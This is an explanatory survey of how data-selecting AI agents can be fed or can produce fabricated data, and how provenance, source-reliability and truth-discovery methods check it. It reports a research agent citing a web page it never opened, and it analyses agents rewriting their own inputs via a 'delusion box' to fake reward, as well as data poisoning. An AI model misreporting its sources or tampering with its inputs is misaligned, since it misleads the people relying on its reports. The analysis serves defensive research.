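# Whether agents that choose their own data can avoid fabricated data, and how they check where data comes from

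## What it means for a system to choose its data, and what counts as fabricated

A data-selecting agent is a system whose own decisions determine which data it observes, retrieves or trains on. Most machine learning has worked differently. In ordinary supervised learning, people assemble a fixed set of examples and fit a model to it, and nothing the model does can change what the set contains. A fixed set is incomplete from the start and becomes outdated. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) give the example of a virtual assistant that learns from a static collection of conversations and soon falls behind world events, culture and the way people talk. They argue that fitting models has become easier than finding useful data, which is now the bottleneck. They propose active collection, in which the system, with or without human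 help, identifies where it is weak and gathers new data in those areas. They distinguish this from prioritized training, which only reorders examples already collected.

A robot exploring a building selects data by choosing where to point its camera. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, selects data by choosing which links to follow and which pages to keep. Jiang and colleagues say that if an assistant turns out to be bad at song lyrics, its developers might send a crawler to collect lyrics for the next round of training. An agent that answers a question by searching the web chooses its search terms, the results it opens and the passages it relies on. A deep-research agent, a language-model system that runs many web searches and writes a cited report from what it finds, does this on a larger scale.

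A bad choice has different consequences for a robot, a crawler and a search agent. A robot that looks at the wrong wall loses a little time, and usually nobody has altered the wall to mislead it. If a crawler keeps a false page, the page's content can end up in a model's weights, where it is hard to find again. A search agent can repeat a false page's content in an answer a minute after opening it, without any training.

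The data a system chooses also influences what it chooses next. Jiang and colleagues imagine an assistant that finds good deals on Amazon and so visits Amazon more often. Its new training data then consists more and more of Amazon pages, until the assistant never looks anywhere else. They call this the bootstrap problem. An early mistake about which sources to use can reinforce itself in the same way.

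People can audit all of a fixed dataset before training, but a data-selecting agent's dataset does not exist until the agent has picked it. An outsider who can guess the agent's selection criteria can write an item that meets them. Placing false or harmful items where a system will train on them or retrieve them is called poisoning.

### Genuine, fabricated, spurious and synthetic data

A system that forecasts river floods might choose which records to learn from. A *genuine observation* is data produced by the process it is supposed to record. For example, a gauge measures the river at 2.41 metres at six in the morning, and the file contains 2.41. *Fabricated data* is data presented as a record of something that nobody observed or that never happened. If the gauge keeper wrote 2.41 in the log without reading the gauge, the entry would be fabricated even if he guessed correctly, because nobody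 took the measurement.

*Spurious data*, such as the flicker in the gauge's last decimal place or a chance match between river levels and lottery numbers, looks informative but carries no usable information about the question. *Synthetic data*, such as a computed flood after 80 millimetres of rain, comes from a model or simulator and becomes fabricated only when someone presents it as observation.

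| Pair | An example that separates them |
|---|---|
| Genuine and fabricated | The keeper reads 2.41 off the gauge; the keeper writes 2.41 without looking. |
| Genuine and synthetic | The gauge's reading for six o'clock; the simulator's value for six o'clock. |
| Genuine and spurious | The last-decimal flicker really came from the gauge and is useless for forecasting, so one item can be both. |
| Synthetic and fabricated | A simulated flood labelled as a simulation; the same file with the label gone and a gauge number added. |
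| Spurious and fabricated | The flicker has an honest origin and teaches nothing; an invented flood has a false origin and may shift the forecast a lot. |
| Spurious and synthetic | A good simulation can improve the forecast although no instrument recorded it; the flicker cannot, although one did. |

Research ethics defines fabrication more narrowly. *A model of the interrelationship between research ethics and research integrity* treats it as intentional, which makes sense when the aim is to decide whom to punish. Misconduct policies mostly exempt honest error, though *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* notes that recklessness can still count, for example when someone publishes a chatbot's output without checking it. Intent makes no difference when a system is deciding whether to use a record, because an invented reading does the same damage whether a person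 made it up deliberately or a model produced it by mistake.

Models do make such errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of research agents on 100 tasks, describes an agent that cited a Volkswagen web page as the "primary source" for the company's ratings from six agencies. The agent's log contains no visit to that page. It had tried to open two other Volkswagen addresses, one 15 times and the other 10, and failed every time. The numbers came either from search output or from the model's memory. Some of them may well be correct, but the citation implies that the agent read a page it never opened.

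The distinction between synthetic and fabricated data is harder to enforce because it depends on a label. *Synthetic Health Data* notes that synthetic data has no agreed definition, and uses the term for data that is informative about the real world but contains little or no actual measurement. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* warns that synthetic datasets could circulate without a label or be used as false support for a published result. In an interview with the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, the bioethicist David Resnik suggested that journals and funders start with a basic definition, and that scientists could sign an honour code certifying that their published data is real. He did not expect any technical fix to be perfect.

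### Where it came from, how good the source is, and whether it is true

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an item before a system uses it. It can check the item's *provenance*, which is the record of where the item came from and what has happened to it since. It can also check *source reliability*, which is the probability that a claim made by a given source is correct. A particular claim can still be false even if its provenance is known and its source is reliable.

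*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (Vitali and Pasqual, 2026) separates a claim's provenance from its truth with statements of the form "according to X". "According to the Renaissance biographer Vasari, Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa" is true and correctly attributed. "According to Vasari, Picasso painted Guernica" is true about the painting, but the attribution is impossible because Vasari died three centuries before Picasso was born. "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC" is correctly attributed, but the date is wrong. In "According to Einstein, the Earth was created in 4004 BC", both the attribution and the date are false.

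Reliability is also separate from the other two. Suppose a river agency's readings are right 95 times in 100, and the forecasting system downloads today's reading straight from the agency's server. The provenance is sound and the source is reliable, but the reading is wrong because driftwood has jammed the float. Meanwhile, an anonymous account that is usually wrong posts the correct level on a forum. A system that used only one of the three checks would misjudge at least one of these two reports, unless it could check the level itself.

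A model's confidence does not show that its data is reliable. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) notes that a gap in a wearable device's data may mean a flat battery, a lost connection or a real change in the wearer's routine, and that high statistical confidence in a model does not show that the sensor works.

In practice, people check whether a number appears somewhere, rather than whether it came from the named source, because that is easier. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested automatic ways of tracing the numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The simplest method, which looks for a matching value, found a match for essentially every number that had a proper source, but it also accepted 87% of the untraceable ones in a held-out sample and 95% in the development sample. The samples were small (60 and 69 claims), but error rates that high are hard to attribute to chance. A matching value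 is therefore very weak evidence that a number came from the source named in the paper.

The opposite mistake is to treat a good citation as proof. *GenProve* (2026) presents a method for attaching sources to generated sentences, and cautions that correct provenance does not make a statement accurate. Well-sourced sentences can also leave out counter-evidence.

In May 2025 the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor said in MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* that they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" behind a much-discussed paper by a former PhD student. According to The Decoder, the paper had claimed that an AI tool at a large US company led to 44% more new materials and 39% more patents, and it was widely covered, including in Nature. MIT cited privacy law in not disclosing what its review found, so the public record does not establish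 what was wrong with the data. An agent that judged sources by institution and press attention would have rated this paper highly.

### What a record of origin can establish

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) traces the history of grading sources from Hume, who in 1748 argued for weighing testimony against the reliability of the witness, to TruthFinder, a 2008 method that estimated the truth of web claims and the reliability of their sources together. The paper criticizes these methods for ignoring the path a claim takes from source to reader, since a reliable source does not help if someone altered the claim on the way.

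*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *claimed* provenance, which is the origin stated in the text, from *role-based* provenance, which is the message's slot in a conversation (such as one reserved for tool output), and *authenticated* provenance, which someone establishes outside the text. If two origins could have produced exactly the same text, a system cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Anyone who can write that text then gets whatever extra trust the model gives to the more trusted origin. To prevent this, the system needs something the writer cannot forge, such as a tag that it checks against a secret key.

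Provenance also helps an agent avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Corroboration* is support for a claim from additional sources, and it counts in full only if those sources are independent. Suppose an agent starts at even odds on a yes-or-no claim and reads a page whose source is right 80% of the time. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second, independent page of the same quality makes them 16 to 1, or about 0.94. If the second page copied the first, the probability should stay at 0.80. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) separates uncertainty about whether an observation is correct from uncertainty about which observations are distinct.

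*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule: two items are independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised origin and they have no origins in common. Under this rule, ten web pages that paraphrase one press release count once. The rule is sensible but not enough, because two documents can share a source that nobody recorded. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) adds that participants who gain from looking independent have a reason to falsify their origins.

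### A rule for choosing, and what it leaves out

Jiang and colleagues also wrote down a general rule for deciding what to learn from next. In the published version, *General intelligence requires rethinking exploration*, it is:

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big(\underbrace{C(m,\pi)}_{\text{learning potential}}+\underbrace{\alpha_D\sum_{m_i\in\hat{\mathcal M}}\Delta_D(m,m_i)}_{\text{diversity}}-\underbrace{\sum_{m_k\in\bar{\mathcal M}}\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,m_k)}_{\text{grounding}}\Big)$$

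Here $m$ is a candidate and $\pi$ is the current model. In the paper, a candidate is usually a whole task environment written as a program, but the rule also applies to a single data point. The system scores every candidate in $\mathcal M$ and chooses the one with the highest score, $m^*$.

*Learning potential*, $C$, is how much the current model could gain from a candidate. It is high when the model does not yet succeed on the candidate but can learn to do so efficiently, without unlearning what it learned elsewhere. For data points, a common choice is *information gain*, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the world from one more observation. An estimate of $C$ has to discount pure noise, which otherwise attracts curious agents. *Diversity* adds a bonus, with weight $\alpha_D$, for distance from the best candidates found so far, $\hat{\mathcal M}$. *Grounding* subtracts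 a penalty for distance from a set of known useful examples, $\bar{\mathcal M}$, each with its own weight $\alpha_k$. Distance could be the number of edits needed to turn one program into another. Without grounding, the authors expect a search to find mostly malformed programs at first, and then well-formed ones that are irrelevant to anything people care about.

We can apply the rule to the river by assuming one earlier find and one known useful record, with $\alpha_D = 0.5$ and $\alpha_k = 1$. The scores below are made up, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

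| Candidate | Learning potential $C$ | Distance from earlier find | Distance from known record | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary real record | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 |
| Plausible invented record | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 |
| Wild invented record | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 + 4 − 10 = 2 |
| Real record of a freak flood | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 + 4 − 10 = 2 |

Both invented records score higher than the ordinary real one on learning potential alone. The real record mostly repeats what the model already predicts. The plausible invented record, however, might show the river rising whenever the wind turns north, a pattern that the model has not learned, can learn quickly, and has no data to contradict.

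Grounding ranks the wild invention last but leaves the plausible one first. A heavier penalty doesn't change this, because the plausible invention and the ordinary record are equally far from the known example. With $\alpha_k = 5$, the plausible invention scores 1 and the ordinary record scores −1. Grounding also ranks the real freak flood as low as the wild invention, because every number in the formula is the same for both. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this last problem in general terms, noting that strong grounding can make a search ignore valuable data that does not resemble the examples.

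They intended grounding to keep the search relevant, so none of this is a flaw in the rule for that purpose. They also suggest that the distance could encode physical law, which would catch data showing a river rising forty metres in a minute, but not an invented flood of ordinary size. The known examples could also serve as *trusted reference data*, a small set of items that people have checked by other means and use to judge the rest, although resembling a checked item doesn't mean that a new item has itself been checked.

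The system therefore needs a separate test for truth, and the timing of that test matters. *VADE* (2026), which turns professional documents into tasks for agents, ties every relationship it uses to a verbatim quotation and keeps the original file. It ranks candidates by difficulty and then verifies those that survive, so a high rank does not replace verification.

The position paper *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* (Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out a programme with the same ambition for language-model agents. It proposes "data-savvy" agents that acquire data on their own initiative, take context into account when processing it, generate their own test data and keep adapting as the world changes. It contains no experiments. Seedat and colleagues note that an agent looking up a restaurant on the open web may meet AI-generated spam, biased reviews and outdated pages.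 In a brief appendix entry on poisoning, they acknowledge that handling data autonomously makes an agent more susceptible to it, and they recommend robustness measures such as anomaly detection, plus metadata on where data came from.

Both remedies are reasonable but limited. Anomaly detection flags items that look unlike the rest, so it has the same weakness as grounding. It misses fakes that resemble existing data and may flag a real record of the freak flood. Metadata on origin helps against a forger only if the forger cannot write the metadata too.

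## The delusion box and the noisy television: does the agent's goal make it prefer false data?

Anomaly detection and metadata about where data comes from defend against outsiders, and they help only if the agent is better off with true data. Some goals are easier to reach with false data. An agent with such a goal has a reason to bypass its own checks, and if it can alter its inputs, it can forge the data itself.

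In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a thought experiment about this. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proved optimal but that no computer can run. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation. Between the world and the agent's sensors sits a *delusion box*, which runs a program $d$ that the agent writes as part of its action. The world produces an observation $o$, and the agent sees $d(o)$. At first $d$ changes nothing. By rewriting it, the agent can turn a reward of 0.2 into a reward of 1, or a camera image into a blank screen. The altered output is fabricated data, since the world never produced it. (Research agents that treat their own output as evidence, a later topic, make a related mistake without any box.)

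### Four goals and one box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

The *reward-seeking* agent values the reward signal, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau calculate that if the agent's average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not before. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

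The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, halved for each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps, while the box can display the same evidence in three. The box is then worth using if its probability exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It would make many errors while learning to predict the real world, which is complicated, but fewer while learning that the delusion box exists. Once it is confident that the box exists, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and makes no more mistakes.

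The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker blind themselves this way because they have to overwrite what they see. The reward-seeker overwrites only the reward and can still see everything else.

The *knowledge-seeking* agent has the utility function

$$u(h)=-\rho(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far. Before it starts, the agent assigns a prior weight to every possible world, each written as a program. $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the worlds still consistent with the history, so minimizing it means ruling out as many worlds as possible. Suppose there are four candidate worlds, each with weight 1/4. Before any observation, $\rho(h)=1$ and the utility is −1. An observation that contradicts two of the worlds lowers $\rho(h)$ to 1/2 and raises the utility to −1/2. If the agent sets the box to display zeros, all four worlds predict zeros, so nothing is ruled out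 and the utility stays at −1. The agent counts its utility only at a fixed number of steps ahead, so only how much it will know by then matters.

In general, an agent that always uses the box can never reduce $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all the worlds that contain a box. By observing the world directly, it can reduce it further, towards the weight of the one true world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It may still try the box to learn how it works, and it would lose no information by using a setting that only swapped zeros and ones.

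In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau offered the intuition that an agent can easily fake a reward but cannot give itself new knowledge by altering its surroundings, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

Ring and Orseau's reasoning is persuasive, but they do not prove it formally. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and the statement about the knowledge-seeker concerns an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of how the world will respond. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proved that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores its world optimally, for a certain class of horizons.

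Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. In these worlds, the reward-seeker tries only to survive, since staying intact keeps the box running. The prediction-seeker has to look at the world to avoid danger, but every look risks a wrong prediction. The knowledge-seeker becomes more cautious but keeps exploring.

### Hibbard's reply: value the world, not the view of it

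Few people want an agent whose only aim is to learn. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary goals. He proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, $q_0$, from its actions and observations. It then computes its utility from the state of the world according to that model:

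$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The sum runs over the possible histories $z$ of the model's internal states, including things the agent cannot currently see. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief rather than from what he sees.

Suppose an agent's job is to keep a sluice gate shut, with utility 1 if the gate is shut and 0 if it is open. The agent programs the delusion box to display "shut". If utility depended on the display, the agent would now score 1. Under Hibbard's scheme, the history includes the agent's own action of programming the box, so a good model reflects that the display no longer depends on the gate. If the agent gave the gate a 30% chance of being shut before, it still does, so its expected utility is 0.3, and it can only raise this by shutting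 the gate.

The designer must describe "gate" before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will later match some structure in it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard acknowledges that the approach cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment beforehand, though he expects it to work for machines that people build for the physical world. He demonstrates it with two simple examples and offers no general proof that such agents avoid self-delusion. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he concedes that the model must also be accurate, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

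The accuracy requirement is the main difficulty for an agent that collects data from other people. The sluice agent knows that it tampered with the display because the tampering is in its action history, but that history won't include a vandal rewiring the sensor. Hibbard's scheme removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but others can deceive it as easily as before.

### The noisy television

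Orseau told Muehlhauser about a different weakness in knowledge-seeking. The 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always produce the same observations. In a world with real randomness, it can mistake noise for information and may stare at a detuned television forever, which Orseau thought could well be called self-delusion.

Suppose the television shows one random black or white pixel per second. Each new pixel halves the weight of the remaining histories, so after ten seconds $\rho(h)$ has fallen by a factor of 1,024. The agent is learning quickly as measured by $-\rho(h)$, but it has learned nothing that will help it predict the eleventh pixel. The static is spurious but not fabricated, because the television did show it.

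Practical agents have the same problem when they use prediction error as a reward. The reward is meant to send an agent with no other guidance to places where its predictions fail, since it can learn something there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with this reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, and many learned to play well without ever receiving a score. But the researchers pointed out that if the world is random, even a perfect model keeps making errors, and the agent will seek out whatever is most random. They had not seen this happen in the games, so they built a test for it.

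The test was a 3D maze with nine rooms, in which the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. An agent without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents that had one in addition to the goal reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The learning curves average only three runs, so they are stronger evidence that the television slowed learning than of how much it did.

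Burda and colleagues also noted that a source that isn't truly random can look just as unpredictable to an agent if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or part of the environment is hidden from it. Encrypted text on a web page, for example, is deterministic but looks random to a reader without the key.

### Surprise and information gain

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) redefined the knowledge-seeking agent for worlds with randomness. The new agent maximizes expected information gain rather than surprise. They showed that it does not treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

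*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the expected gain as

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

Each $\nu$ is a candidate world, $w_\nu$ is its current probability, and $\xi$ is the agent's forecast, averaged over all candidates. The KL divergence measures how much one candidate's forecast differs from that average. If all the candidates make the same forecast, the agent cannot use the observation to distinguish between them, and the gain is zero, however unpredictable the outcome is.

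Suppose an agent can toss a coin it knows to be fair or pull a lever that pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely beforehand. Every coin toss carries one bit of surprise but yields no information gain, because the agent already knows how the coin behaves. The first pull of the lever also carries one bit of surprise, because its overall chance of paying out is 0.5. If the agent already knew which kind of lever it had, each pull would carry 0.469 bits of surprise on average, the entropy of a 90/10 gamble. The difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, is how much the agent expects to learn about the lever from the first pull.

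| Bits | Fair coin | Unknown lever |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, first try | 1 | 1 |
| Expected information gain, first try | 0 | 0.531 |
| Expected information gain, second try | 0 | 0.211 |
| Surprise per try after long experience | 1 | 0.469 |
| Total information available | 0 | 1 |

A surprise-seeker is indifferent between the coin and the lever at first. After one pull of the lever, it prefers the coin, because the lever has become more predictable. An information-seeker pulls the lever until it is nearly sure which kind of lever it has, and never has a reason to toss the coin.

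In a deterministic world, surprise and information are the same, because each candidate predicts exactly one outcome and any uncertainty in the forecast comes from the agent's ignorance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that both kinds of agent are asymptotically optimal there, and that noise distracts only the surprise-seeker. The 2011 definition was therefore sound for the deterministic worlds it was meant for.

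### Approximations that a robot can compute

Calculating the expected gain exactly requires keeping a probability for every candidate world, which is impossible for a large neural network. Researchers have looked for substitutes that need little compute and ignore noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

One substitute is to have the network also predict how much noise to expect and subtract that amount from the prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in a grid of rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer places with the noise than without it, while the agent that subtracted the expected noise visited about as many in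 both cases.

Hou and colleagues instead reward *learning progress*, the drop in prediction error after the model trains on new data. Static is as unpredictable after training as before, so it gives no reward on average, though a single comparison can still show a drop by chance. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that rewarding one-step drops gives spurious reward in noisy places and can do worse than random wandering. Hou and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to estimate the error the old model would have made on average. They prove, assuming simple Gaussian noise, that their reward is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero.

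They tested it on MountainCar, a standard simulation of a car in a valley, and added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers. The table gives the share of the car's possible states that each agent visited.

| What the agent receives reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus forecast noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
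| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least coverage to noise, but without noise four of the six rival methods covered more ground. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the spread for learning progress was about 15 points. The noise-subtracting method, which did well in the grid of rooms, lost 60% of its coverage here, so success in one noisy environment is weak evidence of success in another.

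Disagreement works as a reward because independently trained models make different predictions where they lack data. Once they have seen enough static, they all predict the same average picture, and the disagreement vanishes. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared two disagreement rewards with five other methods on three gridworld tasks. With a noisy television present, only the two disagreement methods kept succeeding, while the other five fell to nearly zero successes. Before the television was added, one of those five had about twice as many successes as CIG on one task.

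The paper's claim that disagreement methods are immune to the television "by construction" is too strong. In its own simulated-ant maze, adding noise reduced the simpler disagreement method's coverage, and in Hou and colleagues' test such a method lost a third. A plausible reason is that the models' predictions about static take time to converge, and until then the television also produces disagreement.

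CIG itself is a refinement of the disagreement reward. It starts from the chain rule for information, which for three observations is:

$$I(w;\,s_1,s_2,s_3)=I(w;\,s_1)+I(w;\,s_2\mid s_1)+I(w;\,s_3\mid s_1,s_2)$$

The total information that the three observations give about the model $w$, beyond past experience, is the sum of what each adds to those before it. CIG estimates this total by taking each step's disagreement and subtracting the part that earlier steps on the same planned route already account for. Ten looks down the same unexplored corridor therefore count for little more than one, as ten copies of one press release should. In one maze, CIG led to ten times as many successes as the plain disagreement reward.

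### A fiction that can be learned

All of these methods lead the agent to ignore the television because its static cannot be learned. They would not do so if the television showed an invented country with consistent weather, politics and geography. As the agent watched, its model's errors would shrink, separately trained models would come to agree, and the expected information gain would be positive from the start, even though the agent would be learning about a fictional country.

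We can measure this with the lever. Suppose the agent cannot reach the lever and instead reads a web page that supposedly reports the results of pulling it. There is a 50% chance that the page is genuine. Otherwise, its author invented another lever, also with a payout rate of 0.9 or 0.1, and the page reports the results of pulling that one. The first report yields 0.531 bits of information in total, the same as a pull of the real lever, but only 0.119 of those bits are about the real lever. An agent that maximizes total information gain therefore has no reason to prefer the lever to the page.

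Reading more reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that after ten thousand reports the page's payout rate is clearly 90%. An invented page could look exactly like a genuine page about a lever that pays this often. The chance that the page is genuine is still 50%, and the chance that the real lever pays 90% of the time stays at 75%. An agent that assumed the page was genuine would be almost certain that the real lever pays 90% of the time.

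The agent needs a model of how its observations come about, in which "the page describes the lever" and "the page describes an invention" are separate possibilities. Its goal must also count only information about the lever, because otherwise learning how the hoax works would count as much as learning about the lever. Hibbard describes people doing something similar when they watch a film. He uses what he sees on the screen to update his model of a make-believe world and leaves his model of the real one unchanged. But he knows that he is watching a film, whereas a forged page is not labeled as false, and the grounding penalty from Jiang and colleagues' rule would not add that label.

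Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked does not apply here either, because it holds only for an agent that writes its own false data and knows what it wrote. False data written by someone else is new to the agent and may offer more information gain than the truth, which the agent partly knows already.

Access to the lever would help the agent far more than further reading. If the agent pulls it once and it pays, the chance that the lever is the generous kind rises from 75% to 96%, and the chance that the page is genuine rises from 50% to 64%. If it does not pay, the chance that the page is genuine falls to 17%. An agent without access to the lever needs another way to test the page, such as checking other facts the page states.

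## Knowledge-Based Trust: estimating how reliable a source is from the facts it states

An agent can check a page's other facts only if it knows which of them are true. It usually has to learn this from other pages, whose reliability it doesn't know either. Computer scientists call this problem *truth discovery*. TruthFinder, the 2008 method for judging web claims and their sources together, was an early attempt to solve it. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google attempted it on the scale of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They wanted to rate websites by how correct their content is instead of how popular they are.

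### Estimating the facts and the sources together

The method starts with programs that read web pages and extract facts in three parts: a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate together amount to a question, and the object is an answer. The model assumes that each question has one true answer, $v^*$, and $n$ false ones. A source $s$ gives the true answer with probability $A_s$, its accuracy, and otherwise picks one of the false answers at random:

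$$p(s\text{ gives }v\mid v^*)=\begin{cases}A_s & \text{if } v=v^*\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-A_s}{n} & \text{if } v\neq v^*\end{cases}$$

The model also assumes that the sources are independent, so the likelihood of all their answers is the product of these probabilities. If every answer is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(v\mid \text{all answers})=\frac{\prod_{s\text{ gives }v}\frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}}{\sum_{v'}\prod_{s\text{ gives }v'}\frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}}$$

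Each source therefore multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by $nA/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the source's accuracy and $n$ is the number of possible false answers. If a source is right 80% of the time and there are ten false answers, the factor is 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. A source that is right only half the time still multiplies the odds by 10, because sources that err at random rarely pick the same wrong answer. The factor falls to 1 at an accuracy of 1/11, the accuracy of a random guess among the eleven answers.

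Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the method sets them all to 0.8 and then alternates between two steps. It uses the current accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts $F_s$ that the source gave:

$$A_s^{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{|F_s|}\sum_{f\in F_s}p(f\text{ is true})$$

The method repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. For example, suppose two sites say that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was born in Wales and a third says New Zealand, an error that Dong and colleagues found on Yahoo's question-and-answer site. With $A=0.8$ and $n=10$, the probability is 97% for Wales and 2.4% for New Zealand. If each site also gave nine answers that are almost certainly right, the new accuracy is about 0.90 for the third site and 0.997 for the other two. In the next round, an answer from the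 third site counts for less than an answer from either of the others.

### Separating reading errors from source errors

The extraction programs also make mistakes. Earlier work by the same group found that these are far more common than false statements on the pages themselves. *Knowledge-Based Trust* gives an example in which five extraction programs try to extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight web pages.

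| Page | Nationality on the page | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | none | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
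| 8 | none | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

If every combination of a page and a program counts as a separate source, USA and Kenya get 12 votes each. Page 1 also looks less reliable than it is, because Program 5 misread it.

To avoid this, the method estimates what each page contains separately from which answer is true. Program 1 reports 99% of the facts that are on a page and 1% of those that are not. A report from it multiplies the odds that the fact is on the page by 99, and a missing report divides them by 99. Program 5 reports 17% of facts whether or not they are on the page, so its reports don't change the odds. Programs 3 and 5 both extracted Kenya from page 7, but the method estimates only a 7% chance that the page contains it.

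That leaves four pages for USA and two for Kenya. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten false answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15. USA has two more pages than Kenya, so it is favored by 15² = 225 to 1, which gives it a probability of 99.5%. In practice, the programs' error rates are also unknown, and the method estimates them along with everything else.

### Scores for 119 million pages

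The Google researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages on 26 million websites. Because 74% of the pages gave fewer than five distinct facts, one version of the method pools small sources from the same website. The researchers scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which the programs had probably read at least five facts correctly. Of these websites, 52% scored above 0.8.

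The true accuracy of millions of websites isn't known, so the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand. They picked 100 random websites with scores above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. A site passed if at least nine of its facts were true, at least nine had been read correctly by the programs, at least nine were on the site's main topic, and the facts were not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Twelve failed because their facts were trivial, two because the facts were off topic and two because of reading errors, with one site failing on two counts. The paper lists no failures due to false facts. This is good evidence that a high score is some indication of reliability, but the sample contained only high-scoring sites, so it cannot show how many accurate sites the method underrates.

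The paper describes a Hindi film site whose extracted facts mostly state that the films are in Hindi. This shows a weakness in the method, because a site can earn a high score with facts that nobody would get wrong, and the score then applies to everything else it publishes.

The researchers also compared their scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Across 2,000 random websites, the two measures were almost unrelated. Only 20 of the 85 sites that passed the manual check had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. An agent that chose sources by popularity would have preferred the gossip sites to most of the accurate ones.

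### Five copies against three independent pages

The formula multiplies votes as if no source had copied from another, so a copied error can outvote correct answers that were checked independently. For example, five sites might carry the same false page, one original and four copies, while three sites publish the true answer after checking it separately. At a factor of 40 per vote, the false answer gets $40^5$ and the true answer gets $40^3$, so the false answer wins by 1,600 to 1. If the system counts the five matching pages as one source, the false answer gets only 40 and loses by 1,600 to 1.

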